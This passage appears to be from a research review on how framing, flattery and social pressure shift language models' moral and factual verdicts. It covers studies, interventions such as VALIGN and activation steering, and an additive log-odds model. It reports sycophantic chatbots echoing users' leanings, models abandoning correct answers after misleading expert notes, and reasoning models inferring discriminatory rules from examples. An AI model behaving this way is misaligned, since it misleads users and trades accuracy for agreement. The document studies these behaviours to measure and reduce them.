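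The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to widen the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, and its result did not differ significantly from having no conversation.

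The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, people who received more agreement stayed closer to their initial position or felt more justified. But the papers compare agreement with different alternatives, and their chatbots probably also talked about different things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user, and choices converged more when that share was larger. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the supportive chatbot encouraged users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, according to their preprint. A chatbot can apparently flatter users without much harm if it also tells them something they had not considered.

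Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less often.

It's less certain that this result extends to personal quarrels. Eight of the 30 decisions had a moral side, and the effect on them did not differ significantly from that on the others. But those eight were mostly choices about sharing money, contributing to a group or supporting a policy. Nobody had to decide whether to apologise to a brother, and people may find it harder to hear that they behaved badly than that they should share more money.

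### When a model should yield

A lower rate of yielding is not always better, because a model that never changed its answer would resist flattery but also ignore a user who had noticed a real mistake. Blandfort and colleagues make a similar point about asymmetry. When BBQ questions asked which of two people had a negative trait, the models chose the poorer person 68% of the time. Cues could move them away from this stereotype more easily than towards it, which seems better than yielding equally in both directions.

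Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield at the right times. They collected 972,000 responses from nine models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models. The models answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options, first without and then with a note above the question. Some notes cited experts, and others cited a majority of respondents. In the strongest expert version, the experts "definitively state" that one option is correct. A note counted as helpful if it named the option that matched the benchmark's label and misleading if it named the other.

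The main measure is the rate at which models corrected wrong answers after a helpful note, divided by the rate at which they abandoned right answers after a misleading one. A ratio above 1 means models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones. The table gives the results for the strongest notes.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the label | 69.1% | 50.3% |
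| Abandoned a right answer after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Abandoned a wrong answer after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Average of the nine models' ratios | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Ratio of the two average rates | 1.26 | 0.99 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can filter social pressure by its direction on factual questions but not on moral ones. The average ratio on factual questions was 1.58, but results varied between models. GPT-4o's ratio was 3.26, while three of the nine models had ratios below 1. The moral result has a larger problem, because the models' first answers matched the labels only about half the time, which is roughly chance.

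In both kinds of trial, the note names the option that the model did not choose, and nothing in the prompt shows whether the note is helpful or misleading. Even a perfectly rational reader could only weigh the note against its confidence in its first choice.

Suppose such a reader answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and 100 with 90% confidence, and is right exactly that often. Suppose it also treats experts as right 80% of the time. When an expert disagrees with one of its answers, the log-odds of that answer fall by 1.39. The reader therefore abandons every answer it gave with 70% confidence, because the log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.54, but keeps every answer it gave with 90% confidence, because they fall only from 2.20 to 0.81.

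| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with 70% confidence, all abandoned | 70 | 30 |
| Answers with 90% confidence, all kept | 90 | 10 |
| Share abandoned | 70 of 160 (44%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The reader never distinguished a helpful note from a misleading one, yet its ratio is 75 divided by 44, or about 1.7. The ratio exceeds 1 because the reader was less confident when it was wrong.

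The same reasoning holds in general. For each question, let *m* be 1 if the model's first answer matches the label and 0 if it does not, and let *f* be the probability that the model abandons that answer when a note names the other option. Let *p* be the share of first answers that match, *F* the average of *f* across all questions, and *C* the covariance of *m* and *f*, which is negative when the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Then:

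- The rate of abandoning right answers is *F* + *C*/*p*.
- The rate of abandoning wrong answers is *F* − *C*/(1 − *p*).
- The second rate minus the first is −*C*/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The ratio therefore exceeds 1 only when *C* is negative. The labels affect the calculation only through *m*. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers and to how firmly it holds them, they divide the questions into "right" and "wrong" at random. Apart from chance variation, *C* is then zero, the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1, however well or badly the model handles social pressure.

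The labels probably carry almost no information about these models' judgments. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had the highest moral accuracy at 53.4%, while GPT-4o scored 48.6%. Chance accuracy doesn't quite prove that the labels are unrelated to the judgments, because a model could be right on 80% of the answers it held firmly and on 20% of the rest, which would average 50% and give a ratio well above 1. This is less likely, since the model would have to be reliably wrong whenever it was unsure.

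Kim and Flanigan tested whether ambiguous questions explain their result by repeating the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. The average ratios were 1.77 for facts and 0.94 for morals. However, the shared answer matched the label in 12,390 of 24,282 moral trials, or 51%, compared with 78% of the factual trials. Moral accuracy was therefore still at chance, which keeps the moral ratio near 1 for the same reason as before.

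This check also shows that the models were not answering at random. Nine coin tosses would produce that much agreement on about 18% of questions, but the models reached it on about 67% of the moral ones. They agreed with one another but not with the labels, perhaps because they share a moral view that the labels do not reflect, because the conversion of ETHICS into two-option questions introduced a fault, or because they favour the same letter. The correct answers were split evenly between A and B, so models with the same letter preference would agree with one another and still match the labels half the time.

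The other check concerns confidence. Misleading notes overturned 41.2% of moral answers and 19.3% of factual answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9. Low confidence therefore does not seem to explain why models abandoned more moral answers than factual ones. But Kim and Flanigan break down results by confidence only for misleading notes, so the check cannot show whether helpful notes worked better. A high probability may also reflect a strong preference for an answer letter instead of a firm moral judgment.

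The claim that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad therefore remains untested, but the finding that they often change their answers under pressure does not depend on the labels. When given a strong note against their first answer, the models changed about 37% of their moral answers, ranging from roughly 11% for Llama 3.1 70B to 65% for GPT-4o mini. There is no baseline for how often answers change without a note, so it is unclear how many of these would have changed anyway. The notes also came before the question, and the model did not see its earlier answer, so the experiment measures deference to a reported opinion more than willingness to back down.

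A fairer test of moral judgment would vary how much weight the social cue deserves. In the quarrel about the dog, the mediator who sides with the narrator could have spoken to both brothers in one version and only to the narrator in another. If a model changes its judgment for good reasons, it should shift further toward the narrator in the first version. Researchers could measure this difference without deciding who was right.

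## Whether reasoning, larger models and interventions reduce the shifts

A model that reasons before it answers can recognise a cue as irrelevant and set it aside, or it can build an argument on the cue. Experiments have found both, so using a reasoning model does not reliably reduce framing effects.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of reasoning |
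|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and colleagues | Pull of the user's wishes, emotional appeals and role-play | Fell by 65% on triage and by 5 to 26% on BBQ |
| Blandfort and colleagues | Pull of three example choices | Rose by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ |
| Kim and Flanigan | Moral answers abandoned after a misleading note | Rose from 37.1% to 50.7% |
| Kim and Flanigan | Moral answers abandoned after a helpful note | Rose from 36.8% to 51.0% |
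| Raiyan | Gap between gifts to a named child and to millions | Grew |
| Huang | Yes/no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.91 without reasoning) | Shrank by 0.70 |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Shift caused by morally relevant context | Hardly changed |

In their written reasoning, the models tended to discount a user's wish on principle, but examples led Grok and DeepSeek to infer a discriminatory rule. Each example in the triage task showed the favoured group being saved even though it had fewer members. Grok worked out that the examples favoured right-handed people, then looked for a hypothesis under which right-handed lives would be worth more. DeepSeek concluded from another set that the task gave priority to the rich. This is a sensible way to read examples, since people usually supply them to show what they want.

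Kim and Flanigan's result is less reliable than the averages suggest. More than half of the rise comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which abandoned 11.5% of its "right" moral answers without reasoning and 90.7% with it. Across the other eight models, the average rose only from 40.4% to 45.7%. Kim and Flanigan report an increase in seven of the nine models, but their table shows an increase in six. Applying the same significance test to the table gives a p-value of about 0.10 instead of 0.02.

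Extra randomness could explain some of the remaining shifts. Reasoning varies between runs, and more randomness would push every rate towards 50%, whichever way the note pointed. For example, GPT-4o's rate rose from 13% to 34%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 68% to 48%. But randomness can't explain Llama 3.2 1B's rate, because guessing between two options would change only half of its answers.

Their factual questions are better evidence because the labels there are meaningful. With reasoning, models abandoned 47.4% of their right answers after a misleading note, up from 31.8% without it, and the ratio of useful to harmful changes fell from 1.58 to 1.18. The models therefore became more easily swayed and less selective about which answers they changed.

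Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had followed a misleading note. In 35% of the factual cases, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave the note's answer. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases, and in 82% the note had affected the reasoning itself. The moral figures depend on labels that the models matched only at chance, so some of the reasoning classed as flawed may simply disagree with the label.

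In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. These models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts, while ordinary models flipped 22 to 28% when their prompts were structured differently. It is unclear how comparable these figures are, because the researchers present the 19.4% as sensitivity to the prompt but also break down the reasoning models' flip rates by type of story rewrite. The reasoning models were still unstable, but the result doesn't show how much reasoning helped.

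Verdicts were less stable when the reasoning showed signs of careful thought. In about 46% of the 9,831 pieces of reasoning, the model re-checked its conclusion. Where re-checking occurred under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed across prompts in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% where it never occurred. Different models tended to re-check the same posts, so difficult cases most likely caused both the re-checking and the disagreement.

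Huang's results show that asking a model to reason does not guarantee that it will. At the "low" setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1%, so a comparison of reasoning "on" and "off" may compare two nearly identical conditions. Where models did reason at length, some format biases shrank and others stayed. Maximum reasoning cut Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not remove its preference for a particular answer word. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the total yes/no bias stayed close to −0.08 at every setting, while the hidden bias towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

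### Why the results differ

Most of these findings would make sense if reasoning strengthens the influence of whatever in the prompt seems relevant to the task. The triage task contains a principle, saving the larger group, and a user's wish gives no reason to abandon it. Examples and expert opinions look more like information than a user's wish does. A named child's story also offers more material for an argument about giving than statistics do.

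The amount of other information also matters. When "unknown" was not an available answer, many BBQ questions contained nothing that could settle the answer, so a survey result might be the best basis available. Consistent with this, reasoning increased the influence of surveys on BBQ and reduced it on triage. Format biases differ because they arise when the model turns a judgment into an answer word. If the reasoning has already stated a verdict, the form of the question has less influence on that last step.

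This explanation is a conjecture, since the studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning. Some models were trained to reason, while others were only prompted to think step by step. A direct test would put the same cue into two versions of a case, one with a clear deciding rule and one without, and record how much reasoning the model produced.

Some of the increases that Blandfort and colleagues found may also come from measuring a cue's influence in log-odds. Huang found that reasoning made an open model's answers follow its own ratings about twice as sharply. A cue that moved the underlying rating by the same amount as it did without reasoning would then move the log-odds about twice as far.

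### Larger models

Emotional wording generally moves larger models less. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, a positive emotion moved the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B about half as far as those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the ratings of the strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly moved. Those two models were also newer, so the trend does not reflect size alone. With unrelated emotional passages, though, negative content affected the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 almost as much as the 1-billion-parameter version.

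Kim and Flanigan used misleading notes to apply social pressure, and measured each model's capability by its accuracy on the factual questions. More capable models were swayed less by the notes on factual questions (correlation −0.78), but not on moral questions (+0.03).

Comparing models from the same family gives a different impression:

| Smaller model | Right moral answers abandoned | Larger model | Right moral answers abandoned |
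|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | GPT-4o | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.5% | Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |

The larger model yielded less in three of the four pairs. Across all nine models, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.13 between capability and yielding. Without Llama 3.2 1B, which was the least capable model and among the most resistant, the correlation is −0.45. Neither correlation is reliable with so few models, but "no trend" may mean only that nine models were too few to reveal one.

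The two findings could both be true. The phrase "feeling joy" gives little reason to change a judgment about buying a puppy, and a model that understands the act better can base its judgment on the act. A statement that experts have settled the question does offer an apparent reason. A model can understand that statement better and still not know whether the experts deserve trust, especially when the prompt gives no information about them.

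The effects of other kinds of framing show no simple relationship with model size. Hwang and colleagues found an average flip rate of 26.1% for Llama 3.2 3B and 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Huang's experiment, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which format biases it had.

### Telling a model to ignore the cue

The simplest intervention is an instruction. When Kim and Flanigan told models to evaluate each question independently of outside consensus, the models changed both "right" and "wrong" moral answers less often. The share of "right" answers that models abandoned fell from about 37% to 16.3%, and the share of "wrong" ones fell almost as far, to 17.2%.

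Because the moral labels carry so little information, these figures can't show how many useful corrections were lost. A simple calculation shows why the loss could be serious. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right, and an adviser's answers are independent of the model's:

| Adviser is right | Model right, adviser wrong | Model wrong, adviser right | Effect of ignoring the adviser instead of following them |
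|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 14 | 24 | 10 fewer right answers |
| 50% of the time | 35 | 15 | 20 more right answers |

Telling a model to ignore all advice helps when the adviser is guessing but hurts when the adviser is usually right. On factual questions, the independence prompt raised the ratio of useful to harmful changes from 1.59 to 1.95, so it did not suppress both equally. A better instruction for a moral case would have the model consider what the adviser knew and whether they had heard both sides.

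An instruction's effect depends on where it is placed as well as how it is worded. Hwang and colleagues told models to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a description and let their core values guide them. For two of the three models, the instruction did little or made the shifts worse when it came before or after the question. In the system message, it reduced the average flip rate by 7.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.9 for Mistral 7B.

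They also report that asking for objectivity or reasoning made framing effects much worse, but the comparison appears to be faulty. With the objectivity prompt, the three models flipped 51 to 53% of decisions, about as often as two independent random choices would differ. Vivid wording flipped 14.0% of Qwen's decisions without the prompt and 53.5% with it. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts also changed the models' answers to the unframed questions. The reasoning version also had a 150-token limit, which could have cut off some answers.

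### Where framing shows up inside a model

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activations or hidden state, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's numbers to show which answer would be most probable if processing stopped there.

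Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure, across the model's layers, how far framing moved the score of its original choice relative to the alternative. The shifts were almost identical in the early and middle layers for decisions that flipped and decisions that did not, but differed sharply in the last few layers. Value-tinted narration was a partial exception, with small differences from the middle layers onwards.

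Framing may have an effect before the final layers. The two groups have to separate by the last layer because a flip is defined as a difference in the final answer. The logit lens also detects only what an early layer would contribute to the answer words, so it could miss a framing that is present there in another form.

The logit lens produced "immediate" and "instantly" for Mistral under time-horizon framing, which suggests that the model represented urgency. For Llama, it produced "tie" and "tied" under vivid wording. The researchers interpret this as ambivalence, but the prompt listed "tie" as an allowed answer, so the words may partly reflect the answer format.

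### Adding a direction to a model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes, while it runs. Researchers record the hidden state for many pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, subtract one state from the other in each pair, and average the differences. This average is a direction that roughly represents the contrast. Adding a multiple of it to the hidden state pushes the model towards one side of the contrast, and subtracting it does the reverse.

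Sauter and Schirmer steered Llama 3.1 8B using directions calculated from its internal states. For each kind of context, such as descriptions of suffering, they subtracted the model's state for the base dilemma from its state for the version with context. They averaged these differences to get a direction, giving more weight to pairs in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then applied the direction at strengths from −5 to +5 to 32 dilemmas that they had not used to calculate it.

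Positive steering increased the model's response to context more than an instruction to emphasise the context did. Negative steering reduced the response and, when strong enough, reversed it, so that context about suffering made the model less willing to break the rule than it was without that context. An instruction to ignore the context worked better than the strongest negative steering only when the context spelled out consequences. Steering lowered scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

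However, the experiment may have cancelled the effect of context without making the model less sensitive to it. The researchers steered the model only on the versions with context, then compared the results with unsteered base dilemmas. Suppose the model breaks the rule 30% of the time in the base version and 40% when the story describes suffering. Steering that lowers the 40% to 30% seems to remove the sensitivity. But if the same steering would also lower the base rate to 20%, the gap is still ten points. A chatbot would have to be steered on every story, because there is no way to tell which ones have a neutral counterpart.

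### VALIGN's three steps

Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, combines a prompt with two internal changes to the model. One change removes a direction entirely from its representations, which can make two versions of a story more alike inside the model.

1. **Value anchor.** The system message contains the instruction to step back from the presentation and rely on core values. With this instruction in place, the researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions and record its hidden state about two thirds of the way through the layers. After removing variation due to style, they scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a value direction, **w**.
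2. **Steering.** When the model reads a case, the software adds a multiple of this direction to its hidden state **h**, giving **h** + α**w**, where α sets the strength.
3. **Projection.** The researchers compare hidden states for framed and unframed versions of many cases, and find the four directions along which vividness and time horizon change them most. The software then removes whatever part of the steered state lies along those directions.

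Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the second represents urgency. A neutral story produces (3, 2) and an urgent one produces (3, 5). Steering adds the same value direction, (0.8, 0.6), to both, giving (3.8, 2.6) and (3.8, 5.6), so the difference between them stays the same. Projection sets the second number to zero in both, which makes the two states identical. It would also remove the difference if the urgency were real, for example if one patient would die within the hour.

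The table gives the average flip rate across the three framings.

| Model | Unaltered | Value prompt alone | Full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced flips in all three models, but the internal changes made a large difference only for Llama. For Qwen, the prompt alone achieved nearly the whole reduction. Tests that removed one component at a time from Llama show how the parts interact:

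| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Value-tinted | Time horizon | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Value prompt alone | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Prompt and steering | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Prompt and projection | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

Steering accounted for most of the gain against value-tinted narration, but it made the model far more sensitive to time horizon and vividness. Much of projection's benefit in the full method comes from reducing that added sensitivity. The prompt alone worked better against vividness than all three steps together. The full method had a clearer advantage when value-tinted narration was combined with another framing, where it cut flips from about 29% to 14%, while the prompt alone cut them to 26%.

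A lower flip rate does not necessarily mean better judgment, since a model that always chose option A would never flip. With VALIGN, Llama's flip rate under framing was about 13%, below the 18 to 23% that plain paraphrases produced in the unaltered model. VALIGN therefore seems to have made Llama's answers steadier in general. Measuring Llama's flip rate under plain paraphrases with VALIGN on would show how much of the improvement is specific to framing.

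VALIGN's effects on accuracy are another reason for caution. On conflicts between social roles, it lowered Llama's accuracy on framed cases by 5 to 14 percentage points and raised Qwen's by 1 to 17. Mistral's accuracy fell by 19 points, to 42%, under value-tinted narration. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model's stated values may conflict with what these cases require. They report gains on medical triage, but accuracy there was between 46 and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

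### Averaging over framings, and training for consistency

Averaging corrects the measurement without changing the model. For example, Huang's estimates of stance combine "approve" and "oppose" questions so that a lean towards "no" cancels out. Someone who asks a chatbot only one of the two questions still gets the biased answer. A service could automatically ask both and combine the results, but every request would then need several runs.

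Averaging also recovers the neutral judgment only if the framings shift the verdict by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example, critical friends moved the verdict further than supportive ones, so the two cued versions average 0.65 instead of the neutral 0.60. Other framings have no natural opposite. A clinical version and a colloquial one can be averaged, but the neutral judgment may not lie halfway between them.

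Consistency training changes the model itself by presenting it with several versions of one case and penalising differences between its answers. A model could avoid this penalty by giving every case the same verdict, so the training data also need pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the answer should change with it.

Kim and Flanigan propose a similar contrast for social pressure, in which a model should accept a cue in one scenario and reject the same cue in another. The well-informed mediator and the one-sided mediator in the quarrel about the dog would make such a pair. Training a model to ignore both mediators would reduce flips but also teach it to ignore evidence.

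The training also needs a target answer when two versions produce different verdicts. The answer to the neutral version is a convenient choice, but if that answer is wrong, training would teach the model to give the wrong answer consistently.

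## A formal model of framing shifts and the assumptions it needs

Consistency training treats the answer to the neutral version as the language model's real view, and any other answer as that view plus the effect of a framing. The simplest formal model of framing, the additive model, writes this as a sum:

log-odds of "wrong" = stance + register effect + valence effect + vividness effect + social-cue effect

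The stance depends only on the case, and each effect depends only on the framing. If a sad telling has an effect of −0.5, it lowers the log-odds of "wrong" by 0.5 in every case. The size of that effect is the language model's susceptibility to sad tellings. A single run returns "wrong" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), where *L* is the sum of the stance and the effects. Sampling the verdict is the only source of noise.

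The additive model is testable because it uses only 200 stances and four effects to predict 3,200 log-odds, one for each of the 16 versions of 200 cases. Temperature divides the log-odds, so an effect of −0.5 at temperature 1 looks like −1.25 at temperature 0.4. Researchers therefore have to correct for temperature before they compare experiments.

### Equal susceptibility, unequal flip rates

The table applies the same push of −0.5 to a close case and a clear one.

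| Case | Stance | "Wrong" before | "Wrong" after | More likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 55% | 43% | Flips |
| Clear | 2.0 | 88% | 82% | Stays the same |

This push flips the more likely verdict only if the stance lies between 0 and 0.5, so the flip rate depends on the share of cases in that range. Suppose the stances in one collection of cases follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The push then flips 19% of verdicts. In a second collection with more clear cases, the curve has a standard deviation of 3, and the push flips only 7%. A language model three times as susceptible would flip 19% of verdicts in the second collection, the same as the first model in the first. Researchers therefore can't infer much about susceptibility from a flip rate unless they also know the stances.

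### Huang's two-parameter fit

Huang separated the two by fitting a similar formula to the yes/no experiments. The stance, *θ*, came from the ratings, on a scale from −1 to +1. For each dilemma, the fit compares a version of the question in which the format favours the rule-breaking course with one in which it favours the alternative:

- Format favours the course: log-odds = (*θ* + *m*)/*s*
- Format favours the alternative: log-odds = (*θ* − *m*)/*s*

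The first parameter, *m*, is the language model's susceptibility to framing, in units of the rating scale. The second, *s*, describes its decisiveness. The smaller *s* is, the more abruptly the language model switches from one answer to the other as its rating crosses zero. In terms of the additive model, the stance is *θ*/*s* and the framing effect is *m*/*s*.

The next table shows why clear-cut answers can hide susceptibility. Each cell gives the probabilities of choosing the course under the two formats. *m* is 0.1 in all four combinations.

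| Rating | Gradual switch (*s* = 0.2) | Abrupt switch (*s* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, nearly undecided | 68% and 44% | 95% and 27% |
| 0.60, clearly in favour | 97% and 92% | 100% and 100% |

A researcher who used only dilemmas like the second would find little or no bias in either column. Answers this close to 0% or 100% are saturated, meaning that a push can barely change them.

Huang found three language models whose average bias was close to zero, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large bias would probably have shown. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. In the fit, it favours the word "no" and, less strongly, the first option, and these two effects partly offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (*s* = 0.03) that the data provide little information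 about its susceptibility.

These diagnoses are tentative. The main text calls GPT-5.4 mini "genuinely robust", but the supplement notes that the model's interval for *m*, −0.12 to +0.09, includes biases that would count as substantial in other models. The interval for Gemini's pull towards "no" reaches zero.

Huang also tested whether the fit could predict new results. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, Huang fixed predictions for ten new dilemmas before decoding any of the yes/no answers.

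| Pull | Original dilemmas | Predicted for new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "no" | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Towards the last option | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

Both predicted averages were close to the observed ones. The fit predicted the average pull towards "no" better than assuming that the old average would hold, but it predicted the average position bias worse. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed biases. The averages were close partly because errors on different dilemmas cancelled out.

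The choice of units can also change a conclusion. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering, the *m* for its pull towards "no" fell by 59%, from 0.42 to 0.17. But its answers became more decisive, so *m*/*s* rose from 1.11 to 1.21. Reasoning therefore reduced its susceptibility in rating units but not in log-odds.

### When a cue is evidence

The additive model also describes how an ideal reader would use evidence. A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if a conclusion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. By Bayes' rule, the cue adds the logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, to the log-odds of the conclusion. The ratio does not depend on what the reader believed beforehand, so the same cue shifts the log-odds equally in close and clear cases.

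The earlier friend, for example, agrees with 80% of narrators in the right and 40% of those in the wrong. The friend's agreement adds 0.69 to the log-odds that the narrator is right. The friend disagrees with the other 20% and 60%, so disagreement adds ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. A rational reader would therefore respond more strongly to this friend's disagreement than to their agreement, because disagreement is more informative when it comes from someone who usually takes the narrator's side.

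The ideal reader also adds the effects of two cues only if the cues are independent once the truth is known. If two friends heard the same one-sided story, their opinions are not independent, and the joint effect of those opinions should be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Effects that don't add up can therefore be a sign of good judgment.

*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, takes this approach. It measures the change in log-odds when a prompt adds an unnamed third party's opinion, and again when it attributes the opinion to the user. If the same opinion has more influence when it comes from the user, the excess may be sycophancy. *BASIL* separately measures whether the user's opinion moves the answers closer to Bayes' rule or further from it.

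*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) keeps the factual content constant, varies only how certain the user sounds and in which direction, and attributes any difference to social pressure. But if confident people are right more often than hesitant ones, certainty is weak evidence, and the correct effect is small but not zero. An estimated effect of 0.5 does not show whether social pressure or evidence explains the difference. Researchers would also need to know how often users who sound certain are right, which is hard to establish for moral questions.

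### The framings preserve the facts

The first assumption is that the stance stays the same when the framing changes. If a rewrite alters the facts, the measured effect includes the effect of the new facts as well as the framing. Suppose one in ten sad rewrites accidentally adds a fact that raises the log-odds of "wrong" by 2. The average measured effect then rises by 0.2, so a true effect of 0.2 would appear twice as large. Such errors are realistic. Two models checked Priest's rewritten complaints, and one found changes that could affect the remedy in about 3% of them, while the other found such changes in about 12%.

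Accidental changes to the facts in random directions would cancel out in the average effect, but they would still flip verdicts and make the language model look more susceptible in some cases than in others. Researchers can estimate these effects by repeating the analysis with only the rewrites that pass a strict check of the facts.

### The stance is stable across instruments

An instrument here is a way of asking for the judgment, such as a rating, a yes/no question or a request for free text. The additive model holds only if all instruments reveal the same stance.

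Huang's results mostly support this. Depending on the configuration, 79 to 97% of the variation in ratings came from differences between dilemmas, and the rest from differences between forms of the question. The free-text choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the stances from balanced yes/no questions. Most of the remaining disagreement between rating forms came from the moral term and the direction of the scale. The choice of moral term ("acceptable", "right" or "should") accounted for about 45% of it, and the choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale for 2 to 3%. The moral terms differ slightly in meaning, so part of this disagreement may be legitimate.

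Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model in a supplementary test, is a counterexample because differences between the dilemmas accounted for only 28% of the variation in its ratings. For a model like this, "the stance" means little more than its answer to one form of the question.

A framing effect can be unstable even when the model's stance is stable. In Huang's supplementary experiment with fully rewritten questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's fitted pull towards "no" changed from almost nothing (*m* = −0.01) to −0.27. If results are not stable across instruments, researchers can report a framing's effect only for the question they asked.

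### Effects are constant in log-odds

Under this assumption, a framing shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether the case is close or clear. Sauter and Schirmer make this assumption in their analysis of human answers, which uses a separate baseline for each scenario and each participant, and a single effect for each kind of context. Spelling out the consequences of breaking the rule raised the log-odds of choosing the rule-breaking action by 0.44. In a typical scenario, that raises the probability from 61% to 71%. In a scenario one standard deviation more favourable to breaking the rule, the same effect would raise it from 84% to 89%.

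The regression assumes this pattern and does not test it. Huang's data provide some support, because the format biases were largest near an even split and shrank as the language models favoured one answer more strongly. The fitted curves explained 63 to 97% of the variation in answers in the tests of bias towards "yes" or "no", and 49 to 97% in the tests of position bias. Much of that fit comes from the ratings, though, since a curve with no framing effect would also predict "yes" for clearly favoured courses of action.

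There might instead be a threshold, beyond which a suggestion is too far from the language model's own view to have much effect. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports such an acceptance window in a study of 78 moral dilemmas. (Its claim that the effects are specific to morality is weaker, because it rests on a comparison with only 17 factual items.) A window would explain why GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions moved towards a user who proposed a rating of +2 but hardly moved for one who proposed +5, although the two users also gave different reasons. If there is such a window, a stronger cue may have a weaker effect, and an average from one collection of cases will not carry over to another.

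To test for constancy, researchers can plot each case's shift in log-odds against its neutral log-odds and check whether the line is flat. This test can mislead them when cases are saturated, meaning that the probability of one verdict is already close to 100%. For example, a shift of −1 from neutral log-odds of 6 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 99.3%, and ten runs of each version will nearly always give ten identical verdicts. The estimated shift is then zero, although the true shift is −1. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly if the language model answers without reasoning.

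### Effects of different framings add

If a sad tone shifts the log-odds by −0.5 and a friend's agreement shifts them by −0.7, a sad story that mentions the friend's agreement should shift them by −1.2. An interaction is any difference between the actual combined effect and this sum.

Measuring effects in percentage points can make cues appear to interact when their effects simply add in log-odds. Suppose the probability of "wrong" is 80%, and each of two cues adds 1 to the log-odds. Either cue alone raises the probability to 92%. Together they raise it to 97%, whereas adding their percentage-point effects would predict 103%, so the cues seem to weaken each other.

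Most evidence on additivity comes from outside moral framing. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that the effects of many small cues on a language model's stated preferences added up in log-odds, and that this held about equally well when the surrounding text was paraphrased. In the FRAGILE experiments, combining vivid wording with value-tinted narration flipped fewer decisions than value-tinted narration alone, but we cannot tell from flip rates whether the underlying effects add.

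In Huang's crossed design, which measures format effects in probability, the largest single pull with the labels A and B was 0.42, and no interaction between the verb, the label and the order of the options exceeded 0.12 in any configuration. With the labels "I do" and "I do not", however, Haiku 4.5 had a pull of 0.76 towards "I do not" when asked whether it approved, and 0.14 towards "I do" when asked whether it opposed. The prompt sometimes assigned "I do" to mean "no", and Haiku may have ignored that instruction and answered in ordinary English. Effects may be less likely to add when one factor changes the meaning of another, which could easily happen with tone and social cues. For example, friends' agreement may sound like comfort in a sad story and like boasting in a cheerful one.

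A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, would settle the question. With two factors, each case needs four versions: neutral, sad, with friends' agreement, and with both. The interaction is

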